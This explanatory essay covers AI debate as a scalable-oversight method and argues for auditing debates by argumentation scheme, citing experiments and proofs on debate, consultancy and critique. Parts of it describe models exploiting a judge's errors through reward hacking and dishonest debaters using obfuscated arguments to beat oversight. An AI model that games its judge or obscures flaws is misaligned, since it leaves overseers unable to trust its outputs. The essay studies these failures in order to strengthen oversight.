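# Using argumentation schemes to measure what AI debate adds for judges

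## Debate, critique and argumentation schemes: the basic ideas

AI debate is a form of scalable oversight, a family of methods that people or weaker models use to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, or for and against a single answer, and a judge decides which debater is right. The judge, a person or a weaker model, knows less about the question than the debaters do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method.

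Argumentation schemes come from philosophy and are much older than AI debate. A scheme is a recurring pattern of everyday reasoning, such as an appeal to expert opinion, that supports a conclusion without proving it. Sorting a debate's arguments by scheme is one way to find out what the judge gets from it. The debate might give the judge new kinds of argument, new facts within kinds the judge has already seen, or the same points in other words.

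### Why a judge may need help

Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. A person cannot perform a robot's backflip, but can recognise a good one. Supervision is harder still when a person cannot demonstrate the task and the answer has a flaw too subtle for them to notice.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a current example of an AI agent assigned to complete a research project in the quantitative social sciences. There is no answer key for the project. A supervisor might read the finished paper in an hour, but a specialist could need days to find a mistake in how the agent cleaned its data or chose its statistical model.

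The difficulty matters most during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards whatever earns high ratings. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. Replacing the raters with an AI judge does not remove the problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) describes how a model in training comes to exploit its judge's systematic errors, and does so more when the judge is weaker than the model.

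Debate rests on the hope that a flaw is easier to understand than to find. An opponent who wants to win will point out the error, so the judge doesn't have to spot it. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others. The formal case for debate also needs further assumptions.

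### How debate, consultancy and critique proceed

In the original game, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads everything and names a winner. Irving and colleagues use the example of where to go on holiday, with Alice answering Alaska and Bob answering Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would pick Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind. It follows a single line of attack and defence rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February.

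A debater's first speech is the opening turn, and later speeches that answer the other side are reply turns. Experiments arrange these turns differently. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds in which both debaters wrote at the same time, up to 150 words each, seeing only the earlier rounds. Michael and colleagues had their debaters open simultaneously and then speak in turn, while the judge commented between rounds and gave a probability for each answer. Their judges could stop at any time and lost a little of their score for each extra round. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) kept all turns simultaneous because earlier work had suggested that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

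Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model, the consultant, argues unopposed for an answer the experimenters assign. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. The judge and consultant take turns asking and answering questions, and then the judge picks an answer. Khan and colleagues allowed the consultant 300 words a turn, twice a debater's allowance, so that judges read about the same amount under both protocols. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of ordinary human feedback, in which a single expert talks to a person who cannot check what the expert says. Any gap between debate and consultancy should then reflect what an opponent adds. However, a consultant that must defend an answer it would not itself endorse may argue badly, which would exaggerate debate's advantage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako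 and Goyal, 2026) therefore uses "open" consultancy, where the model defends whatever answer it produced.

A critique is shorter than a debate. A model states what is wrong with an answer, and the judge reads that statement before deciding. In Kenton and colleagues' notation, A means that the judge sees only Alice's solution, AB adds a critique by Bob, and ABA also lets Alice rebut it. Bob never defends a rival answer. He earns whatever share of the judge's votes Alice doesn't get, so he gains by convincing the judge that her solution is wrong. Kenton and colleagues call both AB and ABA debate, but "critique" is the better word for AB because Alice has no chance to reply. In the version that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic may also agree with the answer. Critiques can also help people outside a contest. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports that people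 looking for flaws in answers found more of them when given model-written critiques.

### The hidden-text setting

Testing these protocols requires questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. A common solution is to hide a text from the judge. Michael and colleagues used hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters read the story, while the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and what the debaters wrote, including short quotations that software verified as verbatim. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn, so a round could reveal at most about 1.8 per cent of an average story. General knowledge helps little with fiction, and in 91 per cent of the debates the judge's starting estimate was within five percentage points of 50 per cent.

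In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explains that access to the hidden story stands in for expertise. The person who has read it plays the expert, and the blind judge plays the layperson. If debate can help the blind judge do as well as the reader, there is some reason to hope that it could help a real expert do better than they could alone.

The stand-in is imperfect because, when the judge has no text, nearly every quotation gives the judge a new fact, so debate can succeed by delivering evidence. Whether debate also helps judges reason about evidence they already have is a separate question. Elasky and colleagues make this point and hide nothing from their judges, who see the programming problem or logic puzzle and the proposed answer but are weaker than the debaters. Carro and colleagues also hide nothing, and ask lay judges about little-known scientific and technological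 developments. Results without a hidden text have been more mixed than results with one.

### Argumentation schemes and critical questions

*Argumentation Schemes* (Walton, Reed and Macagno, 2008) introduces the idea with two hikers in Banff. Bob sees some tracks and says they look like bear tracks, so a bear must have passed. This is an argument from sign. Its premises are that the tracks are there and that such tracks generally indicate a bear, and its conclusion is that a bear passed. The conclusion is not certain, since pranksters could have made the tracks, but it is reasonable to accept it until evidence of a prank turns up. Philosophers call such arguments defeasible, meaning that a person may accept the conclusion for now and withdraw it later without having reasoned badly.

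The argument from expert opinion is provisional in the same way. *On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014) sets out its parts, given here in slightly simpler words:

- Major premise: E is an expert in a subject, and claim A belongs to that subject.
- Minor premise: E asserts that A is true.
- Conclusion: A is true.

Each scheme comes with a set of critical questions, each about one way an argument of that kind can fail. Walton gives six for arguments from expert opinion.

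| Critical question | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is E as an expert? |
| Field | Does A fall within the field that E knows? |
| Opinion | What did E actually assert, and does it imply A? |
| Trustworthiness | Is E personally reliable? |
| Consistency | Does A agree with what other experts assert? |
| Backup evidence | Does E have evidence for the assertion? |

When someone raises one of these questions, the argument lapses until its proponent gives an adequate answer. It then stands again, and grows stronger with each question it survives. It is less clear whether a critic may merely ask a question or must also bring evidence. Walton recalls being stuck on this because some critical questions defeat an argument as soon as a critic asks them, while others have no effect without evidence. The Carneades Argumentation System, a computer model of argument that he describes,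 assigns the burden separately for each question, so the proponent has to answer some and the critic has to back up the rest.

The tradition goes back to Aristotle, whose "topics" were general principles from which a speaker could draw particular arguments. The 2017 article *Argumentation Schemes* (Macagno, Walton and Reed) traces the idea through Cicero, Boethius and the medieval logicians to the Enlightenment, when models of reasoning based on deduction and games of chance displaced it. The modern format dates from Hastings's doctoral dissertation, *A Reformulation of the Modes of Reasoning in Argumentation* (1962), which paired each scheme with critical questions. Walton listed about twenty-six schemes in 1996, and the 2008 compendium has sixty-five. Other taxonomies, such as Jean Wagemans's, classify arguments differently.

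Researchers have begun to apply the format to AI reasoning. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), one model explains its view of a moral dilemma. A judge model then matches the explanation to one of thirteen schemes, rewrites that scheme's critical questions to fit the people and stakes of the case, and asks the first model those questions.

### A short debate with labels

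Suppose two models debate whether the old mill in Calder, an imaginary town, was built before 1800. The early side says yes and the late side says no. The judge has seen neither the mill nor any records. The table lists the two sides' arguments in order.

| | Side and turn | Argument | Label | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early, opening | Lund, an architectural historian, dates the mill to the 1780s. | Expert opinion | New scheme |
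| 2 | Late, opening | Machine-cut nails hold the roof together, and such nails generally indicate a date after 1800. | Sign | New scheme |
| 3 | Early, first reply | Okafor, a surveyor of old buildings, also dates the mill to the 1780s. | Expert opinion | New premises |
| 4 | Late, first reply | Okafor copied the date from Lund's book and never examined the mill. | Objection to 3: backup evidence question | New premises |
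| 5 | Early, second reply | An architectural historian has placed the mill in the 1780s, so the judge should accept that date. | Expert opinion | Restatement |
| 6 | Early, second reply | People in Calder have always believed that the mill is older than 1800. | Popular opinion | New scheme |
| 7 | Late, second reply | Lund has studied only medieval churches. | Objection to 1: field question | New premises |

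A new scheme is a kind of argument that has not yet appeared in the debate, even if it is well known elsewhere. Argument from sign is ancient, but it was new to this debate when the late side mentioned the nails. New premises are facts or reasons not yet given, under a scheme already in use. Okafor's testimony is an example, because the judge had heard from one expert and now hears from another. A restatement repeats an earlier argument in other words, as the early side does when it returns to Lund without naming him.

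Scheme labels alone don't show whether an argument adds a new premise or restates an old one. Arguments 1, 3 and 5 are all instances of expert opinion, where an instance is a particular argument that follows a scheme. A labeller who recorded only the scheme would give all three the same label. The labeller has to compare the premises to notice that Okafor is a new witness and the "architectural historian" is not.

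Objections need slightly different treatment because many of them attack an earlier argument without making a separate case for the other answer. The critical questions provide the labels for these objections. In Walton's example, an astronomer called Bob says that Pluto is not a planet. The reply that Bob is not trustworthy matches the trustworthiness question, and it casts doubt on the argument without showing that Pluto is a planet. Arguments 4 and 7 in the Calder debate also cast doubt without giving a date for the mill, whereas the nails are direct evidence for a late date. The table lists each objection under the scheme it attacks, so a new fact that raises a critical question about expert opinion counts as new premises. This is a convention, and treating every attack on a source as its own scheme would give a higher count of new schemes for the same transcript.

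### What the labels can and cannot settle

Finding out which of these debate supplies and finding out which of them changes verdicts require separate evidence. A judge may ignore many new premises in a transcript, or may change sides after a restatement, either because the judge had not fully understood the point before or because repetition made it seem better supported. The length of a speech doesn't show how much it adds. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit in their early runs, the critic's speeches grew much longer and the critic won on almost all the problems, because the judge was biased towards long text. Carro and colleagues worried that two debaters trained to be truthful would drift towards one position and express the same content in different words, so they told each debater to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its assigned stance.

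A debate can also help the judge without introducing a new scheme. The objection about Okafor stays within expert opinion, but it may be the most valuable thing the judge hears. Two experts had seemed to agree on the 1780s, and the objection shows that both dates come from Lund. The appeal to local belief does introduce a new scheme, but it should move a careful judge very little, since the townspeople may just be repeating what they once heard. The holiday debate is a simpler example. A labeller could label all of it as practical reasoning, the argument from a goal to an action, because the passport and the expedited service both bear on whether the traveller can get to Bali at all. No new scheme appears after the opening answers, yet the judge has good reason to change their mind twice.

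## Theory: when should another argument of the same kind change a judge's mind?

In the holiday debate, arguments from a single scheme changed the judge's mind twice. In their formal case for debate, Irving and colleagues explain how this can happen in far larger disputes. An answer may depend on millions of steps, but two debaters who know where they disagree can lead the judge to the one step the judge has to check.

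### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose Alice adds up eight receipts, for 12, 7, 30, 5, 18, 9, 21 and 14, and reports a total of 126. The true total is 116, but Alice entered the fifth receipt as 28 instead of 18. The judge has time to do a few additions and look at one receipt. Whenever Bob disputes a figure, Alice must split it into two parts and give a figure for each.

| Round | Alice's claim | Bob's objection | What the judge checks |
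|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receipts 1–4 come to 54, and receipts 5–8 to 72 | The 72 is wrong | 54 + 72 = 126 |
| 2 | Receipts 5–6 come to 37, and receipts 7–8 to 35 | The 37 is wrong | 37 + 35 = 72 |
| 3 | Receipt 5 is for 28, and receipt 6 is for 9 | The 28 is wrong | 28 + 9 = 37, then receipt 5, which reads 18 |

Alice's two parts must add up to the figure she is defending, or the judge will see the mistake at once. If they do add up but the figure is wrong, at least one part is also wrong, and Bob can challenge it. If all of Alice's figures are correct, any receipt Bob leads the judge to will match her figure for it. Each round halves the number of receipts in dispute, so a sum of 1,024 receipts takes ten rounds and a sum of about a million takes twenty.

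Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers in an enormous range. Alice gives a count for the whole range and for its lower half, Bob says which half she has miscounted, and they repeat the process on that half until a single number remains for the judge to test. In complexity theory terms, a judge with limited time can use debate to decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy for debates between real models.

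Bob makes the same kind of objection every time, that a step is wrong, so a debate can succeed without new schemes. Each objection concerns a smaller claim than the last and forces Alice to supply new figures, so it isn't a restatement. If Bob had only repeated that the total was wrong, the judge would have learned nothing after the first round.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2025) gives an example from software. A reviewer says that a function in new code returns the wrong value. The programmer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to an existing library. The programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version from the one documented, and the judge looks up the version. The reviewer makes the same kind of objection each time, to a narrower claim,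 though a labeller might count the programmer's appeal to documentation as a new scheme.

The method works on a sum because one wrong entry makes the total wrong. Many conclusions rest on several weak pieces of evidence and can still hold without one of them. For such conclusions, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that only experiments can show whether such debates work.

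### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob could find the wrong receipt because he could add up the receipts himself. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems, in which the honest side often had no such way to find an error. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, but neither could find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

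Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater shows that it has smaller factors by running a standard test, which doesn't reveal the factors, and proving that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing where the factors lie. Splitting the claims further doesn't help, because the honest debater has to guess at every split.

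Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this trick. They were more worried about the physics arguments, because the honest ones were also long and fragile. Two honest arguments already contained around thirty claims each when the debaters had worked through less than half of each argument, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

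Further checks may not help the judge. If an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and the judge picks steps at random, the first step checked will look fine 999 times in 1,000, just as any step would in a sound argument. After a hundred checks, the judge has only a one in ten chance of having found the error. Objecting that one of the steps is wrong is nearly useless unless the debater can say which one. Under the classic rules, a debater who can't identify the flaw loses. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore describes obfuscation as a winning strategy for a dishonest debater.

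The same experiments exposed a problem with repetition. When a randomly selected debater chose the next topic, a dishonest debater could return to the same question every time, and the debate never reached a claim the judge could check. Barnes and Christiano began deducting a small part of a debater's score for choosing where the debate went next, which in effect penalized restatement.

### Writing out every step

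Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, deal with obfuscation by having Alice write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob names one mistaken step, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem, and the number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument. The honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

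One of their examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice must decide which studies to exclude for flawed methods, and for each study she estimates how likely a person is to agree that it has a clear flaw. Suppose she says 75 per cent for one study and Bob objects. The organisers put that single question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 per cent; otherwise Bob wins. The number of ratings needed depends on how far small errors in individual judgments can shift the final conclusion. If that sensitivity doubles, the protocol needs about four times as many ratings.

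Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little of such a transcript the judge has to read. They define Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. Alice records the result of every elementary step, and Bob gives the address of one that is wrong. The judge reads the address, the result at that address and the two inputs to that step. An address among *s* steps takes log₂ *s* bits, so the judge needs at most log₂ *s* + 3, which is about 23 bits for a million steps and about 43 for a trillion. The judge can't use far fewer, because an answer that depends on all *n* bits of the input requires at least about log₂ *n*. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models follow the same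 pattern.

Writing everything out can also be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model's own reasoning may be fairly short while the version a person could check is too long for the model to produce. The debaters must then go back to exploring only part of the argument, and obfuscation becomes a danger again.

### Arguments that can afford to lose a premise

In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, the debaters explore only part of an argument, and Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim, and so on, until a person judges the last one. Alice gains points for correctly identifying an error in Bob's probabilities, and more points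 for larger errors.

Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each claim a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice chooses, Bob is probably off by only ten percentage points, and if she hides the flaw among ten smaller claims in the next round, he is probably off by only one. Alice therefore gains very little from an error she can't locate herself.

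The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. Bob can defeat a delicate argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts, so an honest Alice needs an argument whose conclusion barely changes when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. They corrected the definition in a July 2026 revision of their paper after finding an error in the main theorem.

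*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives an example relevant to counting schemes. Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says 66 do. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a bad paper if he checks one of the 66 at random. If he checks ten, he will miss all the bad ones only about 4 per cent of the time. Now suppose Alice names only 50 papers. A single bad paper could overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The paper's new protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to single errors.

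Every paper on Alice's list supports her claim in the same way, so a labeller would record only one scheme whether she lists 50 papers or 66. Only the number of instances would differ. But her argument must lose with 50 papers and can win with 66.

More checks give a human judge more chances to make a mistake. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a person who questions a single model about a claim, such as that a conference schedule contains no clashes. The person checks randomly chosen requirements and accepts the claim after enough of them pass. Questions that only ask for clarification don't count as evidence. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted, but it also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. Someone who carries out each check correctly 98 per cent of the time has only about an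 82 per cent chance of completing ten without a mistake.

### Why it matters which argument a reply answers

So far the judge has learned only from what the debaters say. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) consider a listener who also learns from what a debater leaves out. They asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing about which of two television channels is better. An expert has written a report for each weekday, naming the better channel that day. The opponent cites Tuesday's report, and the student has time to cite only one report in reply, Wednesday's or Thursday's. The two reports are equally good evidence, but about 69 per cent of the 58 students chose Wednesday's. In a similar question about education in the world's capitals, half of 38 students answered bad news from Bangkok with good news from Manila, and no other city drew more than 21 per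 cent.

Those answers show which reply students expected to persuade, and they could reflect a simple mistake. Glazer and Rubinstein's model shows that a listener can have good reason to prefer the closer reply. Applied to the television example, the model has five reports, each equally likely to favour either channel, and the right verdict is the channel with more reports in its favour. Both debaters know all five reports and can't lie about them. The first debater cites one favourable report, the second cites one in reply, and the listener follows a rule that the debaters know in advance. This is one of the best possible rules:

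| First debater cites | Second debater wins by citing |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose the first debater cites Monday and the second answers with Wednesday. The second debater would have won by citing Tuesday, so the listener can infer that Tuesday also favours the first debater. The first debater then has two reports to the second's one, and has the majority unless Thursday and Friday both favour the second. The listener should therefore side with the first debater, although each has cited only one report. If the first debater cites Wednesday and the second answers with Monday, the first debater wins again, so the same two reports lead to opposite verdicts depending on which came first.

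This rule picks the wrong channel in 3 of the 32 possible combinations of reports. The best rule gets 4 wrong if only one debater speaks and presents two reports, and the best rule for simultaneous debate gets the equivalent of 5 wrong. Glazer and Rubinstein later suggest, in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, that listeners treat a distant reply as an admission that the debater had no closer one. They don't offer the model as a general theory of debate, and this inference is safe only if the debaters know the listener's rule and would have used a closer reply if they had one.

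### What a second argument adds to the first

The Bayesian account of argument quantifies how much each argument should change a judge's mind. *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) examines arguments that textbooks treat as fallacies, including the argument from ignorance, which infers that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true. Each has the same structure as arguments that people rightly accept. "Nobody has found a side effect, so the drug is safe" is weak after one small trial and fairly strong after fifty large ones. Hahn and Oaksford conclude that bad examples are weak because of their content. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) develops this into a theory in which arguments of the same form can differ greatly in strength.

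The calculation uses odds, and even odds mean a probability of 50 per cent:

odds after the argument = odds before the argument × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the answer is true, divided by its probability if the answer is false. In the debate over the Calder mill, leaving the nails aside, suppose the judge starts at even odds. An expert like Lund would have a 60 per cent chance of dating the mill before 1800 if it were that old, and a 20 per cent chance if it were not. Her opinion that it is that old has a likelihood ratio of 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 and the judge's probability that the mill predates 1800 rises to 75 per cent.

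Okafor then gives the same date. If he is as reliable as Lund and did his own work, his opinion also has a ratio of 3. The odds rise to 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. If he copied Lund, he would have agreed with her whether or not she was right, so the ratio is 1 and the judge should stay at 75 per cent.

The judge may not know whether he copied Lund. Suppose there is an even chance that he did. If the mill is early, the probability that he agrees with him is ½ × 100 + ½ × 60 = 80 per cent. If the mill is late, it is ½ × 100 + ½ × 20 = 60 per cent. The ratio is 80/60, or 4/3, which gives odds of 4 to 1.

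| What the judge hears after Lund | Likelihood ratio | Judge's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lund's opinion again, in other words | 1 | 75 per cent |
| Okafor, who certainly copied Lund | 1 | 75 per cent |
| Okafor, with an even chance that he copied | 4/3 | 80 per cent |
| Okafor, who did his own work | 3 | 90 per cent |

If there is an even chance that Okafor copied Lund, he adds only a third of what he could have added. If the judge had taken him for an independent expert, the late side's objection that he copied Lund should lower the probability from 90 per cent to 75 per cent.

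Two arguments are independent here if, once we know whether the mill is early or late, hearing one does not change the chance of hearing the other. Two instances of one scheme can meet this condition. Lund might have used parish records while Okafor dated the timber, so that an error by one would not change the chance of an error by the other. Arguments under different schemes can also depend on a single fact. Suppose a stone above the mill door is dated 1786. The early side could cite the stone as a sign of the mill's age, then Lund's opinion, then local belief. If Lund and the townspeople both got their date from the stone, all three arguments rest on one piece of evidence, and all three would fail if the builders had taken the stone from an older building. A judge who treated them as independent arguments with a ratio of 3 each would reach 96 per cent, when the right figure is 75.

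Debaters also choose what to present, and this can weaken an argument that looks strong by itself. Suppose that ten experts like Lund have studied the mill independently, and the early side needs only one who agrees with it. Even if the mill is late, the chance that at least one of the ten dates it early is about 89 per cent. Hearing that such an expert exists should therefore raise the judge's confidence in an early date only from 50 to about 53 per cent. An opponent who tells the judge about the other nine provides far more useful evidence, and that argument also belongs to the scheme of expert opinion.

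The calculation assumes a judge who takes in each argument the first time. Persuasion experiments can test how people actually respond to repetition. Wording may matter even without repetition. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a person interprets it, so a debate may establish the right claim and still lead the judge to an interpretation that suits one debater. The Bayesian calculation and the proofs about narrowing a dispute to one step both leave out the effect of framing.

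### What an audit by scheme would find in a useful debate

If useful debates work as Irving and colleagues propose, an audit should find few schemes and a series of similar objections, each aimed at a smaller part of the claim than the last. Restatements should be rare, because they bring the judge no closer to a step that can be checked. The judge's opinion should also settle. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for that opinion after different statements. If it still swings with every new statement at the end, they take this as a sign that the debate is failing.

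In doubly-efficient debate, the transcript should contain one very long argument from Alice and one short objection from Bob, so a count of schemes across the whole transcript would mostly describe material the judge never had to read. The Debate Query Complexity results show this even more clearly. An auditor would therefore need to record which passage decided the verdict.

Prover-estimator debate and its successor favour arguments that use the same scheme many times, with separate premises each time. An auditor could test this by deleting one instance at a time and asking a new judge for a verdict. If the argument is stable, most deletions should barely change the verdict, even though the instances together affect it a great deal.

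On the Bayesian account, the judge's probability should change when a debater offers new premises that don't depend on earlier ones, whatever scheme the argument uses. A restatement shouldn't change it, and neither should an argument that uses a new scheme but rests on a fact the judge has already counted. The auditor therefore has to trace each argument to its source as well as label its scheme.

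Glazer and Rubinstein's model implies that good replies should closely address the arguments they answer, so the auditor must record which argument each reply answers. The Calder debate does badly on this measure because the early side never explains the machine-cut nails that the late side opens with. An audit that counted only schemes would credit the early side with a new scheme for its appeal to local belief, but a listener like the one in Glazer and Rubinstein's model would suspect that the early side has no answer to the nails.

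## How consistently people label arguments by scheme

The appeal to local belief counts as a new scheme in the Calder debate only if labellers agree that its scheme differs from that of Lund and Okafor's testimony. Whether they agree depends on their list of schemes, their training, and how much of the argument the debater left unsaid.

### Two taxonomies

Most researchers who label arguments by scheme start from the 2008 compendium by Walton and colleagues. The number of schemes in it depends on which variants one counts separately, but labellers usually work with 60 main ones. Walton and colleagues collected these from arguments that people actually use and provisionally arranged them in three families. The first covers forms of reasoning, such as practical reasoning. The second covers arguments that depend on a source, including attacks on a person's credibility. The third covers arguments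 that apply rules to cases, such as arguments from precedent.

Jean Wagemans, an argumentation theorist at the University of Amsterdam, started from theory instead. His Periodic Table of Arguments combines three features:

- **Order.** In a second-order argument, the premise is about the conclusion as a whole, for example that Einstein said it. All other arguments are first-order.
- **Subject or predicate.** A predicate argument keeps the same subject and changes what is said about it: the suspect was driving fast, because the suspect left a long trace of rubber on the road. A subject argument does the opposite: this mill is old, because the mill next door is old.
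- **Types of statement.** The conclusion and the premise can each be a statement of fact, value or policy, which gives nine combinations.

Together these make 2 × 2 × 9 = 36 types. Each has a code, such as "1 pre VF" for a first-order predicate argument with a value conclusion and a factual premise.

In her first televised debate with Donald Trump in 2016, Hillary Clinton argued that people on the terrorist watch list should not be able to buy guns, because anyone too dangerous to fly is too dangerous to buy a gun. *Annotating Argument Schemes* (Visser, Lawrence and colleagues, 2020) classifies this as practical reasoning from analogy under Walton's taxonomy, because it defends one restriction by comparing it with another. Under Wagemans's Periodic Table it is 1 pre PV, a first-order predicate argument with a policy conclusion and a value premise. Only the Walton label captures the comparison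 with flying, which is where a critic would probably attack. The Wagemans label shows that the premise is a value judgement, so checking facts won't be enough to settle the argument.

### Working through the Argument Scheme Key

Few people can keep 60 schemes in mind while they read. *An Online Annotation Assistant for Argument Schemes* (Lawrence, Visser and Reed, 2019) therefore presents the Argument Scheme Key, modelled on the keys biologists use to identify species. At each numbered step, the labeller chooses between two descriptions, and the choice leads either to another step or to a scheme. Here is the route for the late side's argument from the machine-cut nails in the Calder debate.

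| Step | Labeller's choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not depend on a source's opinion or character | The evidence is the nails |
| 17 | Conclusion is not about an action | It is about the mill's age |
| 32 | Not specifically about values | No value appears |
| 34 | Not about classification or legal rules | No definition or law is at issue |
| 45 | A single step of reasoning | The nails lead straight to the date |
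| 47 | Does not rely specifically on causation | The nails indicate the date without causing it |
| 49 | Relies on an individual case | It concerns this mill |
| 54 | Refers to a characteristic sign | Such nails are typical of later buildings |
| 55 | The sign is present | The nails are in the roof |
| 56 | Premise mentions a sign | Result: argument from sign |

The last choice, at step 56, is not clear-cut. The other option there is that the conclusion is a hypothesis, which leads to "argument from evidence to a hypothesis". The late date could reasonably be called a hypothesis, and an argument can fit both descriptions. A careful labeller could therefore get nine steps right and still choose a different scheme from a colleague.

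### The Clinton–Trump debate

Visser and colleagues carried out the largest study of this kind, on the same 2016 debate. Earlier annotators had divided the 17,190-word transcript into statements and marked 505 inferences, where one statement gives a reason for another. Two labellers who knew Walton's 60 schemes well assigned each inference to one of them, using a decision tree that Lawrence and colleagues later developed into the key. The study therefore didn't test the key. Trained labellers also classified the same inferences under the Periodic Table.

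The labellers left 14 inferences unclassified under Walton's taxonomy and 85 under Wagemans's. Wagemans's Periodic Table requires several separate decisions about each inference, and failing to make any one of them leaves the inference unclassified. The most common problem, which occurred 73 times, was that the labellers could not decide between a subject and a predicate argument. Twelve inferences fitted neither taxonomy. Some were probably not arguments, such as Trump's joke that he would get to Pennsylvania Avenue one way or another, which contains a "so" that makes it look like an inference.

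The ten commonest Walton schemes were:

| Scheme | Inferences | Share of 505 |
|---|---|---|
| Example | 81 | 16.0% |
| Cause to effect | 48 | 9.5% |
| Practical reasoning | 45 | 8.9% |
| Consequences | 40 | 7.9% |
| Sign | 38 | 7.5% |
| Verbal classification | 32 | 6.3% |
| Generic ad hominem (attack on character) | 28 | 5.5% |
| Circumstantial ad hominem (attack on inconsistency) | 24 | 4.8% |
| Pragmatic argument from alternatives | 23 | 4.6% |
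| Values | 15 | 3.0% |

The first five account for 252 of the 505 inferences, about half. The shares are out of all 505 because the printed counts for Walton's schemes add up to 488, not the 491 classified inferences that Visser and colleagues report. The labellers used 38 of the 60 schemes, ten of them only once. Expert opinion, a scheme common in textbooks, appeared three times.

These proportions come from two politicians on television, so they would make a poor baseline for AI debates. Even the two candidates differed from each other. Practical reasoning made up 17 per cent of Clinton's arguments and 4 per cent of Trump's, while personal attacks and allegations of bias made up 7 per cent of hers and 15 per cent of his.

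To measure agreement, Visser and colleagues used kappa, which corrects for the matches that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.723 for Walton's taxonomy and 0.689 for the Periodic Table, and both count as "substantial" on a common scale. Two people who assigned Walton's schemes at random, in the proportions found in this debate, would agree about 7 per cent of the time, so a kappa of 0.723 means the labellers chose the same scheme for roughly three in four inferences.

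Both figures come from the roughly 50 inferences, about a tenth of the corpus, that two people labelled. With so few, sampling error alone means the Walton figure could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.85.

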